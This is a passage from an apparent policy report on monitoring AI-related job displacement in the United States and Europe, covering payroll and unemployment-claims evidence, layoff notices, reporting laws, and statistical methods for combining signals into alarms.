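Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested whether other features of exposed occupations could explain the gap. The table shows how many percentage points young people's employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations lagged behind growth in the least exposed fifth, after adjusting for each feature. It gives results for firms that have used ADP since 2018 and for a larger group that has used ADP since 2021.

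| Adjustment | Firms since 2018 | Firms since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Education matters far more than the other two factors. Adjusting for the share of graduates halves the estimate in the first group of firms and cuts it by more than two-thirds in the second. The remaining estimate in the second group could be due to chance.

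This result may mean that something unrelated to AI hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Alternatively, AI may do best at the written, standardised knowledge that universities teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The data cannot easily separate these explanations, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, and there are few similar jobs to compare.

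In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, employment of young people still fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed ones, and the split extended to workers up to age 30. A problem that affected only graduates would not cause this split. However, the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* finds that employment rates of young adults at every level of education have lagged behind those of other workers, which suggests a wider problem for the young.

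The gap is also much smaller in national data. In the American Community Survey, the US Census Bureau's large yearly household survey, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 2.2 points between 2022 and 2024, with a margin of error that includes zero. In ADP's payroll records for the same years, it was 13.2 points. The two sources agree well in professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 23 points in the payroll data and 21 in the survey. They show opposite results in education, health and public administration, where exposed occupations were 7 points behind in the payroll data and 25 points ahead in the survey.

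Part of the discrepancy comes from a 2024 change in how the Census Bureau weights its respondents. Without weights, the survey's gap roughly doubles, to 4.7 points. The ADP sample also contains few firms with under ten employees and leaves out new firms, so some of the missing young people may have found work at employers it does not cover. An office watching insurers could rely on such payroll data with some confidence, but one watching hospitals or schools should first check it against another source.

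### Interest rates and unemployment risk

Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) summarises the alternative explanation that Iscenko and Curto Millet prefer. The US central bank raised interest rates by more than 5 percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023, the steepest increase in four decades. Higher rates make borrowing and expansion more expensive, and firms stop hiring when they stop expanding.

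Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. Adjusting for this sensitivity hardly changes the gap, as the table shows. They acknowledge that their measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020, which mostly affected industries that make goods. It may therefore understate how hard the 2022 increases hit software firms and banks.

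Frank and colleagues tested the timing with different data. They used records of unemployment benefits from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the risk that a worker in each of 22 broad occupational groups was claiming benefits in a given state and month. This risk is usually 20% to 80% lower in exposed occupations than in unexposed ones. The difference began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, and in some quarters since 2023 it has disappeared. Risk in exposed occupations levelled off after ChatGPT's release, although it should have risen faster if AI were driving the change.

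They also tested whether interest rates could account for this. Once they let the effect of rates differ between exposed and unexposed occupations, the period after ChatGPT's release explained almost nothing more. Without that adjustment, the same data seemed to show a large effect of AI after November 2022. A careless analyst could therefore find an AI effect just by choosing ChatGPT's release as the starting date.

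The result is strong evidence that AI did not cause the rise in unemployment in 2022. The rise also started from an unusually low point, and unemployment risk after ChatGPT's release was similar to its level before the pandemic. The result is weaker evidence about the hiring of young people. New graduates who have never held a job usually cannot claim unemployment benefits, so a hiring freeze can harm thousands of them without adding any claims. The 22 groups are also broad. Customer service agents are grouped with all other office support workers, so a collapse in customer service jobs might not show up in the group's average.

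To cover graduates, Frank and colleagues used career profiles. Before ChatGPT came out, the classes of 2021 and 2022 were already getting fewer of the jobs most exposed to AI than earlier classes had. They were also getting fewer better-paid jobs overall, which again suggests a broad slump. Graduates whose courses had covered more of the skills that language models have, such as writing and coding, found work slightly faster after ChatGPT's release. This suggests that AI had not made those skills worthless, although the course descriptions date from 2017 or earlier and students choose their own subjects.

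Interest rates also don't fully explain the timing, since they stopped rising in 2023 and later fell, while the payroll gap kept widening through June 2026. The most likely explanation is that higher rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom started the decline, and that AI has contributed to it since about 2024. No study has yet measured how much AI has contributed.

### Europe, Denmark and the occupational mix

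Evidence from other countries can show whether the pattern is specific to the United States. *Across the Atlantic*, by Piergiovanni Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues, uses career profiles to compare large firms in the US and the European Union from January 2021 to October 2025. Early-career employment fell in both places after 2022, and fell more in exposed occupations. After the MIT-led team removed changes that affected a whole firm at once, the declines were similar in size.

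This makes purely American explanations, such as a change in US tax rules for software development, less convincing. It does not rule out interest rates as a cause, because the European Central Bank also raised them steeply from July 2022. The study identifies early-career workers by a software estimate of seniority rather than by age, so its figures are not directly comparable with the 19% gap. Results also differ between countries. Piergiovanni Bagnoli and colleagues cite British research that found reduced hiring had led to fewer junior posts, and Finnish research that found no detectable effect in the first two years after ChatGPT's release.

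Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler found that small Danish firms that adopted AI fell below their earlier employment trend because they hired less. Frank and colleagues describe a July 2026 study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, also based on Danish administrative records, that found no measurable effect of chatbots on workers' earnings, even in workplaces where nearly everyone used them. Both findings can be true, because a firm can leave a vacancy empty without cutting anyone's pay. A Danish monitor that relied on earnings would have missed the employment shortfall that Bonin and colleagues found.

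The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, uses a dissimilarity index to measure how much the mix of occupations has changed across the whole US workforce. To calculate the index, the Lab takes each occupation's share of employment at two dates, adds up the absolute differences, and halves the total. If three occupations go from 50%, 30% and 20% of jobs to 47%, 30% and 23%, the differences add up to 6 percentage points and the index is 3%, meaning that 3% of workers would have to change occupation to restore the old mix.

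In an article for Brookings, the Yale researchers describe the labour market as broadly stable 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* reports that the mix of jobs was changing slightly faster than in earlier periods, but that the faster change began before AI was widely used. A later update still found no connection between AI use and employment, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*.

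The index is good evidence against an economy-wide upheaval but almost useless as an alarm for one occupation. Customer service representatives are nearly 2% of US workers. If 15% of them changed occupation within a year, the index would rise by about a quarter of a percentage point, which ordinary changes elsewhere in the economy could easily hide. The index also doesn't measure age, so it could not detect a firm replacing retiring programmers with experienced ones and hiring no graduates.

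### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies job-market data, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former US commerce secretary, estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the estimate assumes that growth would have continued at its 2005–2019 pace. There would then be about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, but there are about 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by some 700,000 since April 2023, while other employment has grown by 4.4 million. The two groups say the gap comes from employers not hiring rather than from layoffs.

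The estimated shortfall depends heavily on the trend line. If white-collar employment would have grown half a percentage point more slowly each year after 2019 anyway, for example because the population was ageing, the expected number today would be more than a million lower and about three-quarters of the shortfall would disappear. The fall of 700,000 is more reliable because it does not depend on any trend. The researchers name higher interest rates and the end of pandemic hiring as other possible causes.

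In the same report's vacancy data, the share of postings open to beginners in industries that use AI widely was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while the share in the economy as a whole hardly changed. Frank and colleagues cite two studies with different results. Work by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that postings for junior and senior roles in highly exposed occupations declined at similar rates, and a Federal Reserve Board study found no drop in hiring where AI adoption was highest. Both came out in spring 2026, so timing could explain part of the difference. Until researchers settle the question, anyone who sees a fall in beginners' vacancies should check the payroll data before issuing a warning.

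### Online discussion as a predictor

All of these records show hiring after it has changed. Cao, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Can Online GenAI Discussion Serve as Bellwether for Labor Market Shifts?*, looked for an earlier signal on Reddit and in news articles. They measured how much these sources discussed uses of language models in 13 broad occupational groups, and compared this with job postings, net hiring, job tenure and time between jobs. They concluded that discussion predicts changes in employment one to seven months ahead, especially in computing, education and the arts.

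Their main tool is a test for Granger causality. One series Granger-causes another if its past values improve a forecast that already uses the second series' own past. To test whether Reddit posts Granger-cause vacancies, an analyst fits two models. The first predicts this month's vacancies from vacancies in the previous p months, and the second adds Reddit posts from the same p months. The test statistic is:

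F = ((R1 − R2) / p) / (R2 / (T − 2p − 1))

R1 and R2 are the sums of the squared errors of the first and second models, and T is the number of months. Suppose T is 25, and adding one month of Reddit posts cuts the sum of squared errors from 100 to 80. F is then 20 divided by 80/22, or 5.5. If Reddit posts were useless, F would exceed 4.3 only 5% of the time, so this result would count as significant. If the same reduction took seven months of posts, F would be 0.36, which is no evidence that the posts are useful. Each added month of posts makes it easier for the model to fit random noise, and the formula corrects for this.

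Despite its name, the test does not show that one thing causes another, but a warning system only needs a dependable predictor. It is unclear whether the prediction would hold in another period. Cao and colleagues' formal tests cover June 2022 to June 2024. Discussion of AI surged once in those two years, after ChatGPT came out, and vacancies were falling for most of that time while interest rates rose. With only one surge and one slump, a test may measure little more than the time between them.

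The number of tests is another reason for doubt. With 13 occupational groups, two sources of discussion, four outcomes and up to seven monthly lags, there are 728 combinations. If discussion predicted nothing, about 36 would still pass at the 5% level by luck, and about seven at the 1% level. Some of the results look like luck. For example, healthcare vacancies appeared to respond within one month, faster than most hospitals could change their staffing plans because of AI. The paper also gives two different delays for education vacancies, about seven months in its detailed results and one month in its summary.

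A significant result also does not show whether the relationship is positive or negative. More discussion of AI in computing could come before a fall in vacancies, or before a rise as firms recruit people to build AI products.

The paper's forecasting tests are more persuasive, because they predict months that were not used to fit the model. Reddit posts improved one-month-ahead forecasts of vacancies in eight of the 13 groups. But each forecast used only ten months of data, and all the forecasts came from the same two years. A much better test would fix a single claim in advance, for example that Reddit discussion predicts computing vacancies five months later, and check it on the data since July 2024. If the claim held, a monitor could get a warning several months earlier than from vacancy data, at almost no cost. For now, a burst of discussion among bookkeepers justifies, at most, calling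 some of their employers.

### What to publish each month

The Canaries Dashboard is a good model for a hiring indicator, but its charts show the number of people employed. An indicator for one occupation should also show hires and departures separately, because their ratio changes before the total changes much. The table gives an invented example for customer service agents in one region.

| | This month | A year earlier |
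|---|---|---|
| New vacancies | 4,100 | 5,600 |
| Share of vacancies open to beginners | 38% | 47% |
| Hires | 3,000 | 4,200 |
| Departures | 4,000 | 4,100 |
| Replacement rate (hires ÷ departures) | 75% | 102% |
| Employment | 187,000 | 194,000 |
| Employment aged 22–25, relative to comparison group | −9% | −2% |

The replacement rate is the most useful line. At 75%, employers lose 1,000 agents a month more than they hire, so employment would fall by about 6% in a year. The monitor can also calculate the replacement rate that would lead to the event it is meant to predict. If trend growth is 1% a year, employment 15% below trend in 12 months would be about 160,500. With departures steady at 4,000 a month, hires would have to fall to about 1,800 to reach that level, a replacement rate of 45%. The published page could show this threshold next to the current rate.

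The monitor should choose the comparison group as carefully as the occupation, and should do so in advance and keep the group fixed. Because education matters so much in the Stanford data, young agents should be compared with people of the same age and similar education in less exposed work. A second comparison, with occupations that are equally sensitive to interest rates, would help to answer the most common objection, which is that interest rates explain the change in hiring.

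Each release should also state which month the data describe, how many employers they cover and what share of records lack a job title. Earlier figures should stay online after revisions. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved how they match job titles to occupations, their simple comparisons hardly changed, but the estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring changed much more. Users of a monthly indicator need to be able to tell such a revision from a real change in hiring.

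For small occupations, three-month totals are more reliable than monthly counts. If the sample contains only 30 hires a month, chance alone can move the monthly count by about a third in either direction, but a three-month total of 90 by only about a fifth. Using the totals would delay detection of a real fall by a month or two, but would produce far fewer false alarms.

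## Reading layoffs and unemployment claims

Layoffs are firmer evidence than a drop in vacancies, though they come too late to warn the workers who lose their jobs. They can confirm an earlier signal and show which regions are losing jobs. They can also warn people who do the same work elsewhere. If one insurer replaces its claims clerks with an AI system, competitors can buy the same system, but their clerks may still have months to prepare.

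Unemployment insurance claims, which laid-off workers file to get benefits, are the fastest official record of layoffs. In June 2026 the California Policy Lab, a research centre at the University of California, and the state's Employment Development Department launched the California AI-Unemployment Tracker, the first state system to sort claims by how exposed each worker's last job was to AI.

### How the tracker scores a claim

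Applicants for unemployment insurance in California pick their last occupation from a menu. The menu's categories come from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, which the US government last revised in 1991, but researchers publish AI exposure scores for modern occupation codes. In *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) scored each old category by averaging the scores of the modern occupations it covers, weighting each by the number of Californians who worked in it in May 2021. Their technical appendix gives the figures for one category, "computing and account-recording occupations".

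| Modern occupation | Californians employed | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| General office clerks | 274,700 | 0.58 |
| Stock clerks and order fillers | 261,130 | 0.18 |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants | 172,560 | 0.64 |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 170,580 | 0.80 |
| All others, including tellers and tax preparers | 445,980 | 0.57 |
| Weighted average | | 0.53 |

Every claim in this category gets a score of 0.53, which counts as high. Layoffs of stock clerks at a warehouse could therefore add to the high-exposure total, although AI can do little of their work. A wave of claims from bookkeepers would look the same as one from secretaries. Applicants also choose which occupation to list, and nobody checks their choice.

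The tracker scores each claim on potential and observed exposure. Potential exposure uses the scale by Eloundou and colleagues, with tasks that need added software counted as half. Observed exposure uses records of what people do with Claude. On each measure, the top quarter of scores counts as high and the bottom quarter as low.

| Group | Potential exposure | Observed exposure |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.49 or more | 0.107 or more |
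| Moderate | 0.12 to 0.48 | 0.011 to 0.106 |
| Low | Below 0.12 | Below 0.011 |
| High group's share of claims, 2023–25 | 30% | 38% |

The observed measure is older and cruder than the one in Anthropic's March report. It is the percentage of Claude conversations from December 2024 and January 2025 that involved each occupation's tasks. Computer programmers account for 6.16% of conversations and data entry keyers for 0.02%, which on its own would be too low for the high group. Data entry keyers score far higher on the March measure because it does not depend on an occupation's share of all conversations. The tracker's potential measure, on which they score 0.89, is therefore the better one to follow for data entry. Hyman and colleagues repeated their main analysis with the March scores, and the statewide result did not change.

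### Results through May 2026

Statewide, claims from the three exposure groups moved roughly in parallel from 2019 to May 2026, excluding the pandemic months. On the potential measure, workers in highly exposed occupations filed 27.8% of claims in 2017–19 and 30.3% in 2023–25. Hyman and colleagues found no statistically significant increase and no sign of a surge in AI-related layoffs.

Some groups did worse. Highly exposed workers with a bachelor's degree filed about 13,000 claims a month when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, more than 22,000 in July 2023 and about 16,000 in May 2026. In the San Francisco Bay Area, claims from highly exposed workers rose by more than half and stayed high compared with the rest of the state. They also rose in the information and professional services sectors, which employ many programmers.

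The timing raises the same doubts as it does for hiring. Claims peaked in July, only eight months after ChatGPT's release, while technology companies were undoing their pandemic hiring. Part of any July peak is also seasonal. The average exposure of Bay Area claims had started to rise months before ChatGPT existed. Hyman and colleagues argue that the pandemic is a poor explanation for claims that were still high in 2026, but they don't attribute the rise to AI.

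The researchers' best comparison is between highly exposed workers in the Bay Area and equally exposed workers elsewhere in California. Unemployment claims in the two groups followed similar trends before November 2022, then rose much more in the Bay Area. This rules out causes that affected all exposed occupations in the state equally, but not trouble specific to Bay Area technology firms, such as a shortage of investment. Each of their comparisons also has only one figure per group per month, so they could not calculate a margin of error.

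Kaymak found that, nationally, workers in exposed occupations were losing or leaving jobs no faster than before. Both findings can be true, since a rise among graduates in one region would barely show up in national data. For a monitor, the most useful part of the tracker is its breakdowns by region and education.

### A check against six known layoffs

Hyman and colleagues also tested whether unemployment claims pick up layoffs that employers blame on AI. They chose six large employers whose "AI-driven" explanation for mass layoffs between March 2024 and April 2025 seemed plausible. They took the planned layoff dates from public notices and counted claims from those employers' workers in the ten weeks before and after.

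Before the layoffs, workers at the six employers together filed about 100 claims a week, in line with normal turnover. Claims jumped in the week of the layoffs and stayed high for several weeks. About 58% of the dismissed workers filed within ten weeks, and a disproportionate share of the claims came from highly exposed occupations.

This is good evidence that office workers apply for benefits, which many people had doubted. But the test was much easier than early warning would be, because the researchers already knew which employers to look at and when. They chose the six employers from a list of technology layoffs, and a technology company that dismissed programmers for reasons other than AI would also have produced a spike in high-exposure claims. The test therefore can't show how often the tracker would raise a false alarm.

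### How large a wave would stand out

The tracker publishes each month's data about two weeks after the month ends. October's came out on 12 November, and November's are due on 17 December. The headline figure is a three-month average of claims from highly exposed occupations. The table shows the figures Hyman and colleagues have published since the summer.

| Data month | Potential exposure | Observed exposure | Seasonally adjusted |
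|---|---|---|---|
| June | 52,300 | 70,300 | No |
| July | 52,800 | 72,500 | No |
| August | 52,200 | 71,800 | No |
| September | 49,900 | 65,300 | No |
| September | 50,500 | 65,800 | Yes |
| October | 49,800 | 64,500 | Yes |

September appears twice because the November release switched to seasonally adjusted figures, which remove the rises and falls that recur every year. On the potential measure, the unadjusted average fell by 4.4% in September, but the tracker's summary describes a modest increase after adjustment. October's figures can be compared only with September's adjusted ones. On that basis, claims fell by 1.3% on the potential measure and 2.0% on the observed one, both within the normal range.

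If a monitor ignores any monthly change smaller than 2,300 claims, the largest change in the table on the potential measure, a one-month wave of layoffs would need to produce 6,900 extra claims to be noticed, because it raises a three-month average by a third of its size. If 58% of dismissed workers file, that means about 12,000 layoffs in highly exposed occupations in one month. Seasonal adjustment should allow a lower threshold. With a threshold of 1,000 claims, about 5,200 layoffs would be enough.

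A slower collapse could go unnoticed in the monthly changes even if it met the definition of sudden automation. Suppose California has 280,000 customer service agents, a tenth of the national total, and employers dismiss 15% of them over a year. That would add 3,500 layoffs and about 2,000 claims a month. The average would rise by about 700 claims in each of the first three months, no more than it moved in an ordinary month this year, and then level off 4% higher.

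The monitor can partly solve this by comparing each month with the same month a year earlier, but counts by occupation would help more. If agents normally file 1,500 claims a month, an extra 2,000 would more than double their count. The tracker breaks claims down by age, education, gender, industry, ethnicity and region, but not by occupation. The department already holds the occupation codes, so it could publish monthly counts for the largest categories at little cost, although it would have to suppress very small ones to protect privacy.

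### Who never files a claim

Claims cover only people who lose a job, qualify for benefits and apply for them. New graduates looking for a first job usually don't qualify, which may be why the tracker shows no particular rise among younger workers. Freelancers and gig workers don't qualify either, so claims data leave out freelance writers and designers whose clients switched to AI. Claims also miss people who lose a job but leave the labour force to study, retire or look after children, find another job quickly, are ineligible because of their immigration status, or don't know they can apply.

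When employers leave vacant posts unfilled, no unemployment claim results. If a bank drops an outside call centre, the agents' claims appear under the call centre's industry, not under banking. A flat line in the tracker is therefore evidence against a wave of layoffs, but not against displacement.

### Advance layoff notices

Layoff notices arrive before unemployment claims. The US Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires large employers to announce mass layoffs 60 days ahead, and several states have their own versions. California's law covers layoffs of 50 or more people within 30 days at sites that have employed at least 75 people in the past year. It requires the employer to notify the workers, the state, the local workforce board and local elected officials.

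Suppose a company files a notice on 1 March and dismisses 200 agents on 30 April. Most of their claims would arrive in May and June, and the tracker would show the first of them in mid-June. Agents at other companies could have read the notice three and a half months earlier.

Small firms never appear in these notices, and larger ones can stay below the limits. Under California's definition, a company could dismiss 45 people a month for a year, 540 in total, without it counting as a mass layoff.

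Until recently the notices also didn't indicate whether AI was involved. In 2025 New York became the first state to add a question about AI and automation to its form. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, reports that in the year since, no employer has cited AI in a notice. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what counts and whether employers must answer.

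### Job cuts that employers attribute to AI

Employers are much more willing to mention AI in public. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts US employers announce each month and the reasons they give. Employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2026, according to Giella, compared with 54,694 in the same period of 2025.

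AI's share of all announced cuts rose faster still, from about 5% to 21%, but much of that increase came from a fall in other cuts. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, counts 692,510 announced cuts from January to November, down 41% from a year earlier, with government cuts down 92%. A monitor should therefore track the number of AI-attributed cuts rather than their share. These cuts would be less than 1% of all US layoffs and discharges, which have usually exceeded 1.5 million a month in recent years.

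The monthly figures are erratic. Employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI in November, more than 16 times as many as in October, according to a Chinese financial news report, 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). A few large announcements can cause such a jump. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November, their highest monthly total since at least 2012, and Procter & Gamble said that month that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Challenger counts announced plans, so some of November's cuts may take years to happen, and retirements may account for part of them.

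The change in which industries cite AI may be more informative. In Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, says that consumer goods makers and insurers, not only technology companies, now cite AI. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, the most on record for the industry. Blumenfeld does not say how many of those cuts the insurers blamed on AI, but anyone monitoring insurance jobs would still have good reason to ask the other large insurers about their plans.

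### Why firms overstate or understate AI's role

New York's forms and Challenger's count are hard to reconcile. If only 3% of the cuts attributed to AI nationwide were in New York, they would amount to more than 4,000 jobs. Some of those layoffs may have been too small to require a notice, but probably not all of them were. More likely, firms describe the same cuts differently to investors and to a labour department.

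Replacing staff with AI sounds better to investors than losing customers or having hired too many people. A firm may also credit AI with savings it only hopes for, or mention AI when it is moving the work abroad. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) contrasts employers' statements with labour data that do not support them.

Some layoffs that employers truthfully attribute to AI are not displacement, because the employer's own AI did not take over the work. A technology company may dismiss marketing staff to pay for data centres, or a homework-help website may dismiss tutors because students now ask a chatbot. A monitor would be wrong to treat the first case as evidence that marketing can be automated.

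Employers have an incentive not to cite AI as a cause of layoffs on an official form, because doing so invites bad publicity, trouble with unions and questions from lawyers. The manager who fills in the form may also not know how much AI contributed, particularly if the firm installed the system two years ago and is now closing an office for several reasons.

A monitor can test an employer's claim that AI is behind its layoffs by checking whether the employer names the work that AI will do. Challenger and the labour-data company Lightcast say a layoff plan should name this work, according to Human Resources Director. The monitor can then check whether the AI system is already running, and look six months later for advertisements for the same jobs. If employers attribute 20,000 cuts to AI in a month, but only 5,000 come with a named task and a working system, the monitor should publish both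 numbers. The true total could be higher than 20,000, because neither number includes cuts that firms made because of AI without saying so.

### Laws that require reporting

Several legislatures want more detail than New York's question provides. Connecticut passed a law in June 2026 that has, since October, required employers to state in layoff notices whether the cuts are connected to AI or other technological change. California's SB 951, which the governor signed on 30 September, goes further, but Giella reports that it will not take effect until July 2027.

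SB 951 applies when a mass layoff happens wholly or substantially because AI or other automation is replacing jobs. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), the employer must state how many people it is laying off for this reason, in which occupations and where, and must list the job functions it will automate and the type of technology. The state will publish summaries of the notices and a statewide total every quarter. A monitor needs almost exactly these details to warn similar workers elsewhere.

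However, an employer can avoid all of these questions by deciding that AI was not a "substantial" cause, a term the law does not define. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) notes that the size thresholds, the 60-day period and the penalties have not changed, so small and gradual layoffs still do not appear in WARN notices. The maximum penalty for failing to give notice is $500 a day, a small sum for a large company. The California Chamber of Commerce still opposed the bill because of compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

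Two other proposals would cover more than mass layoffs.

| Proposal | What employers would report | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York AI Labor Information Act | AI's effects on hiring and business practices, every year, from firms with more than 50 employees | Passed both houses in June 2026; awaiting the governor's signature in early September |
| US AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Layoffs related to AI, reported to the Department of Labor for a public report | In the Senate since 2025 and the House since June 2026; not passed |

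The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026) describes the New York bill, and *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026) reports that its supporters were still pressing the governor three months later. Annual reports would be too slow to give early warning, but they would cover firms that cut hiring without laying anyone off.

Earlier versions of SB 951 would have done this much faster. They required an employer to notify the state when it permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI, even if everyone in that occupation kept their job. Since firms usually cut hiring first, such a notice could have come months or years before any layoffs. According to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 951 (Reyes)* (2026), the state expected an earlier, broader version of the bill, which included the hiring notice, to cost $1.8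 million to set up and at least $400,000 a year to run. Legislators removed the requirement before the bill passed. The Employment Development Department must instead report on AI and hiring by 1 January 2028, and may recommend bringing the notice back in that report.

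## Combining signals into an alarm and testing it

Benchmarks, usage records, spending, hiring data and layoffs each produce false alarms when used alone. Combining them can remove most of these false alarms, provided the signals go wrong for different reasons.

### Base rates and false alarms

Sudden job losses are rare, so most alarms are false even when the signal is good. Suppose, with invented figures, that a monitor watches 400 occupations and 8 of them have sudden job losses in a year, a base rate of 2%. A signal that catches 80% of those 8 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 392 would raise about 6 true alarms and 20 false ones.

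Suppose the monitor has a second signal of the same quality and raises the alarm only when both signals flag an occupation. If their errors are independent, the two signals together catch 64% of the events (0.8 × 0.8) and wrongly flag 0.25% of the other occupations (0.05 × 0.05). That gives about 5 true alarms and 1 false one.

Real signals are often wrong at the same time. For example, vacancies and payrolls both fall in a recession. If the second signal also flags half of the first signal's false alarms and nine in ten of its true ones, the pair gives about 6 true alarms and 10 false ones.

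| Rule for raising an alarm | Events caught, out of 8 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 6.4 | 19.6 | 25% |
| Either of two, independent errors | 7.7 | 38.2 | 17% |
| Both of two, independent errors | 5.1 | 1.0 | 84% |
| Both of two, shared errors | 5.8 | 9.8 | 37% |

The same arithmetic can give each occupation a probability, which is more useful than a yes or no. The monitor starts from the odds of the event and multiplies them by a ratio for each signal:

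new odds = old odds × (hit rate / false-alarm rate)

A base rate of 2% means odds of 2 to 98, or 0.02. The signal has an 80% chance of firing before an event and a 5% chance otherwise, a ratio of 16, so when it fires the odds rise to 0.33 and the probability to 25%. If a second, independent signal with the same ratio also fires, the probability rises to 84%. If the second signal does not fire, the odds are multiplied by 20% / 95% instead, and the probability drops to 6%. When the signals share errors, the second ratio must be measured only among occupations that the first signal has already flagged. In the example, that ratio is 90% / 50%, or only 1.8.

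A monitor should pair signals that give false alarms for different reasons. Records of AI use can jump because a supplier launches a new product, and hiring can fall because interest rates rise, but neither cause would usually produce both changes in the same occupation. A rise in automated use of AI together with a fall in hiring is therefore better evidence of automation than a fall in both vacancies and hires, which rising interest rates could cause on their own.

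### Combining exposure scores

Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, tested whether a combination of measures predicts job loss better than a single one. They collected monthly records from every US state's unemployment insurance office for 2010 to 2020, which show how many people were receiving benefits and what work they had last done. From these they calculated unemployment risk for each broad occupational group in each state and month:

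unemployment risk = claimants / (claimants + people employed)

If 2,000 former office workers in a state claim benefits and 98,000 people do office work there, their unemployment risk is 2%. The study had 140,274 such figures. Employment was a poor substitute for them. In Nebraska's computing occupations, the share of employment and the risk of unemployment rose together, so someone tracking only employment would have missed the people losing their jobs.

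Each of the exposure scores that researchers had published over the previous decade explained little of the variation in unemployment risk on its own. The best, the Mannheim estimate based on Frey and Osborne's labels, explained 10.7%. Frey and Osborne's own scores, which have a weak record as forecasts, explained 0.1%. The scores also differed in which occupations they rated as exposed. On average, one score explained 11% of the variation in another.

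Frank, Ahn and Moro then combined the scores with a method called LASSO, which chooses a weight for each score so as to minimise:

sum of squared errors + λ × sum of the weights' sizes

The second term penalises large weights. A higher λ makes the penalty stronger, and scores that add little end up with a weight of zero. The combined scores explained 29.8% of the variation. A baseline model using state, year, month, education and skills explained 57.4%, and adding the scores raised this to 75.5%.

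That large improvement supports an alarm less than it appears to, because most of the scores never change and so cannot explain why an occupation's risk rises from one year to the next. With only about 22 occupational groups in the data, a dozen fixed scores can come close to identifying each group. The model may mostly have learned that some groups, such as construction workers, always claim more benefits than others. The improvement held up on records the researchers had left out of the calculation, but those records came from the same decade.

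The weights are also hard to explain as effects of AI. In the full model, exposure to robot patents went with higher unemployment risk, while exposure to language models went with slightly lower risk. The records end before language models could do much office work, and Frank, Ahn and Moro state that they did not establish what caused the unemployment. Which scores predicted well also varied by place and year. Patent-based scores predicted best in California, for example, so a state that used a national model's weights could easily get poor predictions.

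A monitor can use the same method with better inputs, such as monthly figures for automated use, AI spending and hiring. The model should predict the change in unemployment risk six or twelve months later, because predicting the risk in the same month gives no warning.

### Thresholds and slow drift

The simplest alarm goes off when an indicator crosses a fixed line. Suppose the replacement rate for customer service agents, the number of hires per 100 departures, averages 100% and has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, a measure of how much it normally varies. The monitor could set the line three standard deviations below average, at 88%. If the variation follows a bell curve, chance alone pushes the rate below 88% in about one month in 740. Checking a watch list of 400 occupations every month, or 4,800 checks a year, would therefore produce about six false alarms a year. Setting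 the line two standard deviations below average, at 92% in this example, would produce about 109.

A fixed line is slow to detect a decline made up of small shortfalls. A cumulative-sum test, which factories have long used to notice machines drifting out of adjustment, adds the shortfalls together:

new total = max(0, old total + z − 0.5)

Here z is the month's shortfall in standard deviations. Subtracting 0.5 keeps small random dips from adding to the total. The total never goes below zero, so a run of good months cannot offset a later decline. The alarm goes off when the total passes 5. The table shows a hypothetical decline in the replacement rate.

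| Month | Replacement rate | Shortfall (z) | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 95% | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 97% | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 94% | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 95% | 1.25 | 2.75 |
| 6 | 93% | 1.75 | 4.00 |
| 7 | 92% | 2.00 | 5.50 |

The test raises the alarm in month 7, although the rate never came near 88%. With these settings, it detects a lasting shortfall of one standard deviation in about 10 months on average. The fixed line takes about 44 months and gives slightly more false alarms. A sudden fall to 75% would cross the fixed line in its first month, so it makes sense to run both tests.

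These figures are calculated as if each month's random variation were independent of the last, but hiring is seasonal and one bad month often follows another. Whoever builds the monitor should first remove the seasonal pattern, then choose a threshold that would have given a tolerable number of false alarms in past data.

### Comparison groups and small samples

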